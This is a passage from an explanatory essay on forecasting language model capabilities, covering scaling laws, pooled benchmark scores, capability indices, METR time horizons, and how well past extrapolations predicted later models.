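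The check also covered only a short distance. By the 6 × *N* × *D* formula, GPT-3 used about 3.2 × 10²³ operations and PaLM about 2.5 × 10²⁴, which is about eight times as many, or 0.9 orders of magnitude. The forecast passed the test over that range, but it covered three to six orders of magnitude.

Finnveden added PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in May 2023. Google had not disclosed PaLM-2's size, but according to figures leaked to CNBC, it had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of text. Since the training methods had also changed, he considered two estimates of its effective compute, 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. PaLM-2's average score was close to the trend under both estimates, so the scores weren't enough to determine which was right.

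Finnveden used Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about 60 times GPT-3's compute. OpenAI had reported results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks he had been using. GPT-4 did better than predicted on ARC Challenge, about as predicted on HellaSwag, and worse on WinoGrande and DROP, which combines reading comprehension with arithmetic. Its average matched the trend, though he had expected improved methods and fine-tuning to put it above the trend.

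These four benchmarks were also nearly saturated, which makes a forecast look better than it is. If a curve predicts 92% and the maximum score is 100%, no model can beat the prediction by more than 8 points. GPT-4's result is good evidence that scores kept rising with scale, but weak evidence about the shape of the curve.

### A new scaling law for old scores

The forecast also moved for a reason that had nothing to do with benchmark scores. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling law, named after a model they had trained to test it. They found that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Their formula for reducible loss, the part of the loss above the floor, is

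reducible loss = 406.4 · *N*^(−0.34) + 410.7 · *D*^(−0.28).

The first term falls as a model gets larger, and the second falls as the model is trained on more text. The formula gives these results for Google's two models, using the leaked figures for PaLM-2.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 0.042 | 0.192 | 0.234 |
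| PaLM-2 | 340 billion | 3.6 trillion | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.174 |

PaLM-2 has the lower expected loss although it is the smaller model. But its position on the graph depends heavily on the leak. If Google had used half as many tokens, its reducible loss would be 0.201, and PaLM-2 would lose nearly half its lead over PaLM.

To put the GPT-3 models on the new axis, Finnveden first used Kaplan and colleagues' law to find the smallest model and amount of text that would give each published loss. He then entered those numbers into the Chinchilla formula instead of the actual sizes and the 300 billion tokens, because he doubted that the smaller models had been set up to make good use of so much text. The two approaches' compute estimates differ by a factor of about 4 for the smallest models and 1.6 for GPT-3.

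The forecast became more optimistic even though the benchmark scores hadn't changed, because under the new law a developer needs less compute to reach a given loss. From the curves, Finnveden now estimated that an average of 90% was about one order of magnitude away and 95% about three.

When PaLM came out, a reader tried to measure this shift by overlaying the old and new scaling curves, and concluded that 10²⁵ operations could now do what had previously required 10²⁷. Finnveden replied that the overlay left out a correction he had already made, since his version of the old law increased the data faster than the simple version. He added that the two papers' losses were hardly comparable. For example, the Chinchilla formula has a floor of 1.69, while others had estimated the loss of ideal text prediction at about 0.7, apparently in different units.

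The new law had the opposite effect on forecasts that start from a fixed model size, pushing the milestone further away. Ajeya Cotra had estimated the compute needed to train a model with roughly as many parameters as the human brain has connections. Under Chinchilla, such a model should be trained on more text per parameter, which takes more compute. When Finnveden redid part of Cotra's calculation, the median compute rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

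### Averages are easier to predict than tasks

Finnveden's checks involved only three new models. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen tested this kind of forecast more systematically by extrapolating from smaller models to larger ones, using results from 11 model architectures spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. For a tenfold increase in compute, his predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks.

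Pooling helps because better-than-expected results on some tasks offset worse-than-expected results on others. If the errors on 23 tasks were independent, an average error of 18 points per task would shrink to less than 4 for the pooled score. Owen's pooled error was 6 points, which suggests that many tasks share some of the error, though the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard aren't a random sample. Adding more benchmarks would not remove an error that they all share, such as one caused by a wrong estimate of the new model's compute or a change in training methods.

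Errors also grow with the distance extrapolated. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with less compute to predict the performance of the one trained with the most, then repeated this with ever smaller models. It measured performance by the pass rate, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. Forecasts for 1 or 100 attempts were useful if the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute, while forecasts for 10,000 attempts required at least about a thirtieth.

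Within that range, the typical error for 1 or 100 attempts was about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. If the true rate is 20%, an error of that size gives a forecast of 17% or 23%, which is good enough for most purposes. Beyond two orders of magnitude, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. These results come from one benchmark, but Finnveden's original forecast extrapolated three to six orders of magnitude, well outside the range where the forecasts worked.

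The difficulty of a forecast depends on where models are on the S-curve as well as how far the trend is extended. Ho and colleagues note that Owen found forecasts especially hard before models reach the steep part. Many different curves fit a series of scores near zero. Pooling easy and hard benchmarks helps with this too, because at any time models will be on the steep part of the curve for some of them.

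### Bends beyond the last data point

The logistic curve rises in a single smooth S, but some abilities improve slowly for a long time and then much faster. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that allows for such bends, which they call breaks. With one break it is

error = *a* + *b* · *x*^(−*c*₀) · (1 + (*x* / *d*)^(1/*f*))^(−*c*₁*f*),

where *x* can be compute, model size or the amount of training data. Far below *d*, the last factor is close to 1, and the error above its floor *a* falls as a power law with exponent *c*₀. Far above *d*, it falls faster, with exponent *c*₀ + *c*₁. The constant *f* determines how gradual the change is.

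The last factor shows how much the bend has already reduced the error. The table gives its value when *c*₁ is 1.

| Scale relative to the bend | Sharp bend (*f* = 0.05) | Gradual bend (*f* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| One half | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| At the bend | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Twice | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Ten times | 0.10 | 0.09 |

A gradual bend affects results at scales well below it, so a forecaster with precise data has some chance of noticing it. With the sharp bend, the error at half the bend's scale differs from that of a curve with no bend by about one part in 20 million, which is too small a difference for any realistic number of training runs to reveal.

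Caballero and colleagues found this limit when they trained small models to add four-digit numbers. For each size of training set, they averaged the results of more than a thousand runs. The curve bent toward faster improvement at about 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of it only when their data included training sets of at least 720 examples.

The formula extrapolates well when the data reach past a bend. It gave the most accurate extrapolations on 75% of 20 language tests and 69% of the image-recognition tests, while the best rival formula did so on 10% and 14%. Ten of the language tests used results on BIG-Bench tasks, and the formula was the most accurate on seven of them. On one of the other three, a unit-conversion task, its error was about seven times that of the best formula. All ten results came from models with 262 million parameters, which are tiny by current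 standards. With enough breaks, the formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so only accurate predictions of held-out results are evidence for it.

After Finnveden's 2023 update, one of the paper's authors told him that S-curves do not extrapolate accurately and that he should use a broken law instead. Finnveden replied that this roughly meant extending the line through the most recent points, and that his data were too noisy for that. A practical alternative would be to fit a separate power law to all scores above about 50%. This would assume that how fast models improve from chance level does not help predict how fast they approach the maximum, which he found plausible.

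This is a serious criticism of the logistic curve, which is symmetrical and so predicts late progress from early progress. In the example where a score rises from 50% to 80%, switching to a power law multiplies the extra compute needed to reach 95% by about six. Finnveden's data were not enough to show which curve was right.

### Probabilities of the wrong options

Loss can fall smoothly without a similarly smooth rise in scores on a multiple-choice test. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces where the smooth trend is lost. It examines five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and compares models at several stages of training.

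To score such a question, a test program typically takes the probability that the model gives to the text of each option, out of everything the model could have written. It then rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1, and counts the answer as correct if the right option has the highest probability.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result for each question tracked training compute after each step in calculating the score. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the start. That share fell to about 40% when the calculation included the wrong options, and marking each answer right or wrong reduced it further. Using the Brier score, which gives credit for being nearly right, did not restore predictability.

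Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40% on a question with four options. The answer counts as correct if each wrong option gets 20%, but as wrong if one of them gets 50%. A model can also get worse at a question while improving at text prediction. For instance, the right option might rise from 10% to 20% as the model grows, while a wrong one rises from 5% to 25%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but that for a given probability of the right option, the probability of a wrong one can vary by several orders of magnitude.

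They argue that averaging over questions does not fully solve the problem. When probability shifts from one wrong option to another, the effect on the score depends on whether either was close to becoming more likely than the right one, so the shifts need not cancel out. But they also cite Gadre and colleagues (2024), who found clearer trends in averages over dozens of benchmarks than in single tasks, which agrees with Owen's results. Pooling therefore seems to remove a good part of the noise, though it cannot remove all of it.

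This study covered models of up to 13 billion parameters and only tests scored by probabilities. Recent models that reason at length before writing an answer are not scored by comparing the probabilities of the options. Their scores are difficult to predict for other reasons, but this mechanism applies mainly to older results, including many from the GPT-3 period.

### Forecasts from small models since 2025

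Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) report the clearest negative result in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They reanalysed other researchers' published data on how task performance relates to loss. After a suitable transformation, performance should follow a straight line, but it did so closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend.

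*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes tasks whose results look nothing like an S-curve. On some, larger models do worse, and on others, performance first falls and then recovers. A forecaster who saw only the fall would wrongly predict further decline. In a pooled score, tasks that improve steadily outnumber these, so the average can look regular even though many of its components are not.

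Other researchers have had more success extrapolating over smaller ranges of compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted curves relating accuracy directly to training compute, using models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ operations. It then predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error below 3 percentage points. A plain power law did slightly better than a broken power law and was generally more robust to changes in the cut-off between small and large models.

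The fit left out results less than 5 points above chance because they were too noisy. This is a reasonable way to get a stable curve, but it means the method was not tested on abilities that had yet to appear. The largest models in the study used only about 1/500 of the compute that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4.

A good fit to past results also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of a single model, OLMo-3-7B, and used them to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. On HellaSwag, every method explained more than 90% of the variation in the early results, but the curve based on loss overestimated the final accuracy by 9 percentage points.

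A measure based on expert examples of the target task missed by only 0.3 points. It probably did better than loss because loss covers all kinds of text, and its relationship to one particular task can drift during training. This is encouraging for developers who want to predict a specific ability and can inspect their own models, but outsiders usually have only the published scores. The test also involved predicting the results of further training on one model, which is easier than predicting the results of a larger model.

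Together, these results support extrapolating average scores by about one order of magnitude, and sometimes two, when the models share a training method. They give little support to forecasts of single tasks or of abilities that small models lack entirely.

### From compute to pooled capability

Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to their Rosetta Stone scale. Their model does not use compute to estimate capability, so they could examine the relationship between the two afterwards. They assumed that

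capability = *k* · ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* shows how much extra compute helps and *b* stands for the quality of the methods. A higher *b* means that a developer needs less compute for the same capability.

Compute and methods have improved together, so a line fitted through all the models would overstate the effect of compute by including some of the gains from better methods. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated *k* within model families whose members shared the same data and training methods. Only three families had enough results, each a generation of Meta's Llama with four models. Using the average *k*, they calculated *b* for leading models and measured how fast it rose.

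| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly rise in *b* | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times (7 to 50) |

The average *k* is 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. The three families together give a range of 1 (no improvement) to 50 for this factor. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 estimate but saw no strong reason to leave it out.

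Ho and colleagues got a higher central estimate, a ninefold fall each year, when they followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones. The formula also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. If some methods help large models more than small ones, *k* changes over time, but Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this.

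The uncertainty in *k* affects some forecasts much more than others. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 capability units apart on this scale. To match GPT-5 using GPT-4's methods, a developer would need about 500 times GPT-4's compute with the average *k*, about 190 times with the LLaMA 2 value, and about 6,300 times with the LLaMA 3.1 value.

Predicting a score from a given amount of compute is safer. Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 2, and a developer trains a successor with 100 times the compute and the same methods. The successor's predicted score is 82% using the average *k*, 75% using the lowest value and 86% using the highest. A forecaster can have a fairly good idea of what the next large model will score and still be very unsure how much compute a distant milestone requires.

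### What training compute leaves out

Leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, while better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year at constant compute. If both figures are right, more than half of the progress came from better methods, which a graph of capability against compute leaves out. A trend fitted to models from different years combines the effects of compute and methods, so it works as a forecast only if both keep improving in the same proportion.

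The compute of leading closed models is often secret as well. Finnveden could calculate PaLM's from published figures, but a year later he needed a leak for PaLM-2 and an outside estimate for GPT-4. With the average *k*, a threefold error in such an estimate shifts a model's expected capability by 0.18 units, or about four months of frontier progress. An error of that size is tolerable when the trend spans several orders of magnitude of compute, but it can hide or create a deviation from the trend when a forecaster compares neighbouring generations.

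Training compute has also become harder to define. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), and the compute used for the larger model doesn't appear in the small one's total. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models for this reason, and they warn that generating large amounts of artificial training text causes the same problem. Fine-tuning can also change scores out of proportion to the compute it uses. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older models nearly caught up with newer ones of equal compute once both had been fine-tuned on the same kind of task.

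Thinking time breaks the link between training compute and score more directly. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness more than tripled between low and maximum reasoning effort. Both scores come from the same training compute, so no curve with training compute as its only input can predict both. A forecaster has to choose a reasoning effort first, and it isn't obvious which setting of a 2026 model corresponds to GPT-3, which answered without any separate reasoning.

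One response is to include more inputs in the formula. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the broken law so that model size, training data, training steps and the number of steps used at test time can all vary at once. They report considerably more accurate extrapolations than with earlier formulas, including one that reached ten times further in several inputs at once. However, when only one input changes, the new formula reduces to the broken law, so it cannot reveal a sharp bend beyond the data either. It also requires the value of every input for every model, and outsiders often don't know even the model size and training data of closed models.

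## Extending a pooled trend to later dates

A forecaster can plot scores against release dates without the figures that closed companies keep secret, but extending the trend assumes that whatever raised the scores will keep raising them at the same pace. Better methods supplied about 0.3 of the 0.55 capability units that leading models gained each year on Ho and colleagues' scale. If compute has the average effect seen in Meta's Llama families, gaining the other 0.25 would require multiplying training compute by about 4.5 every year. A straight line drawn three years ahead therefore assumes that developers will use about 90 times as much compute by then, and that their methods will keep improving at the old pace. If compute stopped growing while methods kept improving, the gain projected for three years would take five and a half.

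### The Rosetta Stone forecast

Ho and colleagues made a forecast of this kind in late 2025. They estimated a yearly gain of 0.45 to 0.67 units (95% interval) and extended the line to October 2028, where it reaches about 4.4. GPT-5, the best model when they wrote, scored 2.65. The rise would be twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. They call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend.

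They also used their formula linking capability to METR's time horizons to convert the result into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The number of weeks depends on the hours worked in each. At 4.4, the formula gives about 115,000 minutes, or 1,920 hours, which is 11 weeks of continuous work or 48 weeks of 40 hours.

| Capability in October 2028 | Hours | Weeks of 168 hours | Weeks of 40 hours |
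|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 (GPT-5 plus three years at 0.45) | 440 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 4.40 (the stated forecast) | 1,920 | 11 | 48 |
| 4.66 (GPT-5 plus three years at 0.67) | 5,020 | 30 | 125 |

METR counts working time, so a one-month task takes about 167 hours, and the last column is the one to compare with a person's job. Both ends of the published interval match the third column, so Ho and colleagues seem to have divided by the 168 hours in a calendar week. Their central figure of 17 weeks is harder to reproduce, because 17 calendar weeks corresponds to a capability of 4.5. That many calendar weeks equals 71 weeks of working time, so a reader who takes "17 weeks" to mean four months of somebody's work will underestimate the forecast about fourfold.

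The interval is also too narrow because it seems to reflect only the uncertainty in the yearly gain. The formula itself comes from models with horizons of a few hours at most, and the forecast applies it 1.3 units above the level at which METR's old tasks ran out.

### A line that stopped in September 2024

To test such a forecast on past data, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to leading models up to the start of September 2024 and extended it over the following year. They deliberately chose a cut-off as close as they could find to the worst time to forecast. The forecast was slightly too low, and every model that set a record after the cut-off was one of the new reasoning models.

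The apparent size of the error depends on where the line begins. Epoch AI published index values for the same period in a table from September 2026. Five models in the table set records from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. A line through those five rises 2.3 points a year and predicts 131 for August 2025, when GPT-5 came out with 150. Adding LLaMA-65B, a Meta model with a value of 110 that came out 18 days before GPT-4, raises the slope to 9.3 points a year and the prediction to 140. Ho and colleagues' slope for the period before April 2024 is equivalent to about 8 points a year, much closer to the second line. Epoch AI starts its trend at GPT-4, which it considers the first true frontier model in the standard data. A forecaster who had done the same in 2024 would have missed GPT-5's value by 19 points.

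Models without reasoning continued much as before. According to Epoch AI, the best of them improved by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025 and scored 137.6. Reasoning models started at about that level in September 2024 and improved by 14 points a year. A forecaster could not have predicted from the scores before September 2024 that a second, steeper trend was about to begin.

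### The forecast so far

One unit on Ho and colleagues' scale equals roughly 24 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so their trend of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year, with an interval from 11 to 16. Epoch AI's newer line for reasoning models uses data from 1 September 2026 and extends to January 2027. The table's third column starts from GPT-5's score of 150 and adds 13.1 points a year.

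| Model | Date | Ho and colleagues' rate | Epoch AI's line | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.5 | 155.0 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 161.0 | 162.0 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 164.1 | 165.3 | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by 11 November 2026 | 166.5 | 168.0 | 174 |

Epoch AI used the first two models to fit its line, so their closeness to it is only weak evidence that the trend extends to later dates. Astra does test the extrapolation, though only over a short period, because it came out two days after Epoch AI took its data. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a value of 166, which is within a point of the line. Its values for the two domains fall on either side of the line, at 170 for mathematics and 164 for software.

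By contrast, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174, higher than the trend before Astra would have predicted. The trend line would not reach 174 until about April 2027, so the model is about five months early. Its score is at the upper edge of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval, and about one new record in twenty should score that far above the line or further even if the trend has not changed. A second record that far above the line would be much harder to attribute to chance.

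The frontier also advances in steps, so the measured pace depends on the end date. No model beat Claude Fable 5 between 9 June and the end of August. From GPT-5 to 31 August 2026, the frontier gained 11.7 points a year. Three days later, with Astra included, the figure was 15, and by 11 November it was 19. Ho and colleagues' interval contains the first two figures but not the third.

Refits add a smaller uncertainty. Epoch AI's table from around the end of 2025 listed Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. By September 2026 they were at 153.1 and 153.3, which reversed their order. Llama 3-70B, far from the frontier, moved up by 3.4 points. Astra has appeared on Epoch AI's pages with both 166 and 167. Over 13 months, a one-point shift in a score changes the yearly rate by about one point, so refits can account for a difference between 14 and 15 points a year, but not one between 13 and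 19.

A change of method may matter more. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's switch to its current method of computing the index. The September projection used 500 resampled versions of the data, which suggests that it predates the switch. If so, the 174 and the line it beat were computed with different methods, which could account for part of the gap. A strict comparison would recompute the line with the new method, leaving out Astra and everything after it.

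So far, the capability half of the Rosetta Stone forecast has been too low, if it has been wrong at all. The forecast of 4.4 units corresponds to about 192 index points. Leading models are at 174 and would need to gain only 9 points a year to reach 192 by October 2028.

The evidence is less clear for the half of the forecast expressed in hours. The formula gives Astra a horizon of about 36 hours and Claude Fable 5.2 about 125 hours, or three working weeks. The first figure is close to the work week that Faisal reports for recent models. But in the OpenAI data that Naam compares with METR's chart, the horizon for 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predict. The extrapolations and the OpenAI data can both be accurate for their own kinds of task, since the index and METR's suite consist of work that a program can mark.

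### How far back the line goes

An extrapolated trend depends heavily on which years of data the forecaster includes. In METR's January 2026 table, the 50% time horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the full data, which begin in 2019, but every 88.6 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in that table. Extending the trend one year from that point gives a horizon of about 19 hours at the slower rate and about 93 hours at the faster one.

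| | Doubling every 196.5 days | Doubling every 88.6 days |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 19 hours | 93 hours |
| After two years | 70 hours | 1,600 hours |

The reported work week, about 40 hours, falls between the two figures for November 2026. The figure is second-hand and can't replace a measured horizon, but it fits neither rate well.

An error in the starting point matters much less in the long run than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 were at the top of METR's interval, 2.3 times the estimate, every later forecast would also be 2.3 times higher. Every milestone would come 1.2 doublings earlier, which is three and a half months at the fast rate and under eight months at the slow one. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with every doubling, which Kwa and colleagues illustrate with a calculation that starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes.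 At a doubling time of 218 days, reaching a horizon of one working month would take about eight doublings, or 4.8 years from o1's release.

The Rosetta Stone forecast is just as sensitive. Starting from GPT-5, the same formula gives a horizon in October 2028 of about one working year at Ho and colleagues' main rate of 0.55 units a year. It gives about 11 working weeks at 0.42, their rate when models from before 2023 are included, and about five working years at 0.689, their rate after April 2024. The stated interval for the yearly gain excludes both the lowest and the highest of these rates.

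No choice of time window for fitting the trend is neutral. A long window averages over periods when developers worked in different ways. A short window contains few models, and a single jump, such as the arrival of reasoning models, may look like a lasting change of pace. Forecasters can at least check which window length would have predicted best in the past.

### Testing forecasting rules on past data

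Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of progress: the general index, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index built from mathematics benchmarks and one built from WeirdML. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a specific date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models only, measured how well it predicted the results of models released in the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the procedure.

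On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for models with reasoning and one for those without. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. This may be because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted. It may also be because there was only about a year of earlier data against which to detect a change. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check a model's answers and reward correct ones during training. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check.

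This favours a short window, but the best-performing rule required hindsight, because the analyst has to know that reasoning models need a separate trend line, and nobody could have known that in the summer of 2024. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the division is not clean, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer in the same few months.

Over six months, several curves that bend upwards predicted almost as well as the two lines. Suppose one forecaster expects a constant 14 points a year, while another expects the pace to start at 14 points a year and rise steadily by 2.8 each year. After six months their forecasts differ by about a third of a point, which no test on real models would detect. After three years they differ by nearly 13 points, or almost a year of progress. Success at six months is therefore weak evidence about which curve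 to trust for 2028.

Most forecasters want to predict the score on a particular benchmark, and a pooled measure can be an intermediate step. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods. The direct method fits an S-curve that predicts the score from release date or training compute. The indirect method uses a straight line to predict a pooled measure for the leading models, then an S-curve to convert that measure into a score. One pooled measure they tried was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. The other was the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models.

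They split 38 models into four groups by release date and used the earlier groups to predict each later group's scores on six benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for leading models, in percentage points.

| Pooled measure used in between | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

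Using the principal component as an intermediate step cut the error of forecasts from release dates by a third. This is good evidence for pooling, although very few of the 38 models were leading ones at their release and the exact figures are noisy. A trend that fits closely can still forecast poorly. Leading models' Elo ratings closely followed a straight line against compute, with an *R*² above 0.91, but the forecasts that used this line had the largest error, 19.7.

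Release dates were good predictors only for the leading models. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models from a single quantity, the release date gave the largest error, 14.6 points, compared with 6.8 for the principal component. This is expected because companies release weak models every month, so the date helps estimate roughly how good the best model will be but is almost no help in predicting any other model's score.

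Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores for January 2026, using Elo ratings as an intermediate step because these were available for nearly every leading model. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected 54% with a simple harness of their own and 87% with the best published harnesses. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they expected 55% and 66%. The SWE-bench forecasts differ so much because the harness had a large effect in the data, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple harness and 62% in the best one. A forecast's date alone therefore doesn't specify the test conditions it applies to. They also warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had left out the growing use of computing power at answer time.

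### Forecasting from the causes

The other way to forecast is to model what drives the trend. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what happens to time horizons if developers can't go on increasing their compute as fast as before. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its training methods. Researchers improve the methods by running experiments, which also takes compute, and good ideas become harder to find over time. Once this process has settled down,

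growth of horizon = *e* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of compute.

Here *e* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective training compute rises by 1%, *λ* measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. From 2019 to 2025, horizons and compute both seemed to grow at constant rates. If so, *e* must have been constant too, and the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. At OpenAI the two rates were nearly equal, so the horizon would double about every six months if compute quadrupled every year, and about once a year if compute only doubled every year.

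Whitfill and colleagues checked the constant *e* on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. A straight line with one shared slope explained about 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon within families, and 95% after a correction for small models trained on unusually large amounts of text. They don't regard this as decisive, because the points level off somewhat at the top and most of the horizons were converted from benchmark scores rather than measured directly.

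The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. In it, compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Compared with a simple extrapolation, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is always shorter than the 50% one, so more of its growth remains when the slowdown begins. If the levelling-off is real, the delays are much longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% success arrives seven years late instead of two.

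Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The assumption of constant growth is a bigger problem. METR's own figures show horizons doubling much faster since 2024, and the theory can't explain this unless compute growth sped up to match. Reasoning models look like an improvement in method that arrived sooner than compute growth would imply, and another such improvement could offset part of a slowdown.

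There is no sign of the slowdown yet, but it was not projected to start by now. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

The table compares dates for the same milestone, a 50% horizon of one working month. The first three rows apply the rates given above.

| Basis of the forecast | Date |
|---|---|
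| METR's doubling time since 2024, from Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2027 |
| Ho and colleagues' line and formula, from GPT-5 | Summer 2027 |
| METR's doubling time since 2019, from Claude Opus 4.5 | July 2028 |
| Kwa and colleagues' doubling time, from o1 | Autumn 2029 |
| Whitfill and colleagues' model with slower compute growth | 2033 |

The dates span more than six years, and the four simple extrapolations alone span more than two and a half. The choice of window and starting model matters almost as much as whether the forecaster allows for a slowdown. When the early dates arrive, they can be tested only if METR or somebody else has enough month-long tasks to measure such a horizon.

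All five leave out the possibility that AI systems take over a large part of AI research. Whitfill and colleagues exclude it explicitly, since in their model only more compute can speed up the search for better methods. Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, and greater investment in methods to offset part of the slowdown. But they thought substantial automation of research was likely once horizons reached tens of hours, and that it would then bring a one-month horizon sooner. If the reports of week-long tasks are right, leading models have now reached horizons of tens of hours.

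## Predicting abilities that no pooled benchmark tests

All five dates concern tasks like METR's, mostly software and research problems that a program can grade. Readers of such forecasts often care about other abilities, such as managing a project or coming up with a new scientific idea. A pooled score may still be useful for predicting these, because a few underlying capabilities seem to explain most of the differences between models' scores. If a task that a model has never attempted draws on the same capabilities, the model's existing scores should predict how well it will do.

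An analyst can tell from existing scores how many capabilities are needed to describe the models, but needs results on a new task to tell whether it depends on those capabilities.

### Components and factors

Suppose many models have taken four tests, two of knowledge and two of agent work, in which a model has to carry out a series of actions. Scores have a correlation of 0.8 between tests of the same kind and 0.6 between tests of different kinds. Epoch AI found similar figures across 15 real benchmarks, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories.

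Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the four scores with weighted sums of them. The first sum uses the weights that make it vary as much as possible from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Each later sum is found the same way but must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Analysts usually rescale each test's scores to a variance of 1 before PCA, so the total variance here is 4.

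| Component | Weight of each knowledge test | Weight of each agent test | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 15% |
| 3 and 4 | differences between two tests of the same kind | | 0.2 each | 5% each |

The first component is in effect a model's average score, and the second is the gap between its knowledge and agent results. Together they account for 90% of the variation, so two numbers describe a model almost as well as four.

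Factor analysis separates what a test shares with other tests from what is peculiar to it. With a single factor and standardised scores,

score = loading × factor + part specific to the test.

If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on the same factor, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The factor then accounts for 81% of the variation in one test and 64% in the other, and the rest is noise or skill that no other test requires. Principal components include some of that remainder. Researchers usually report a component's share of all variation but a factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

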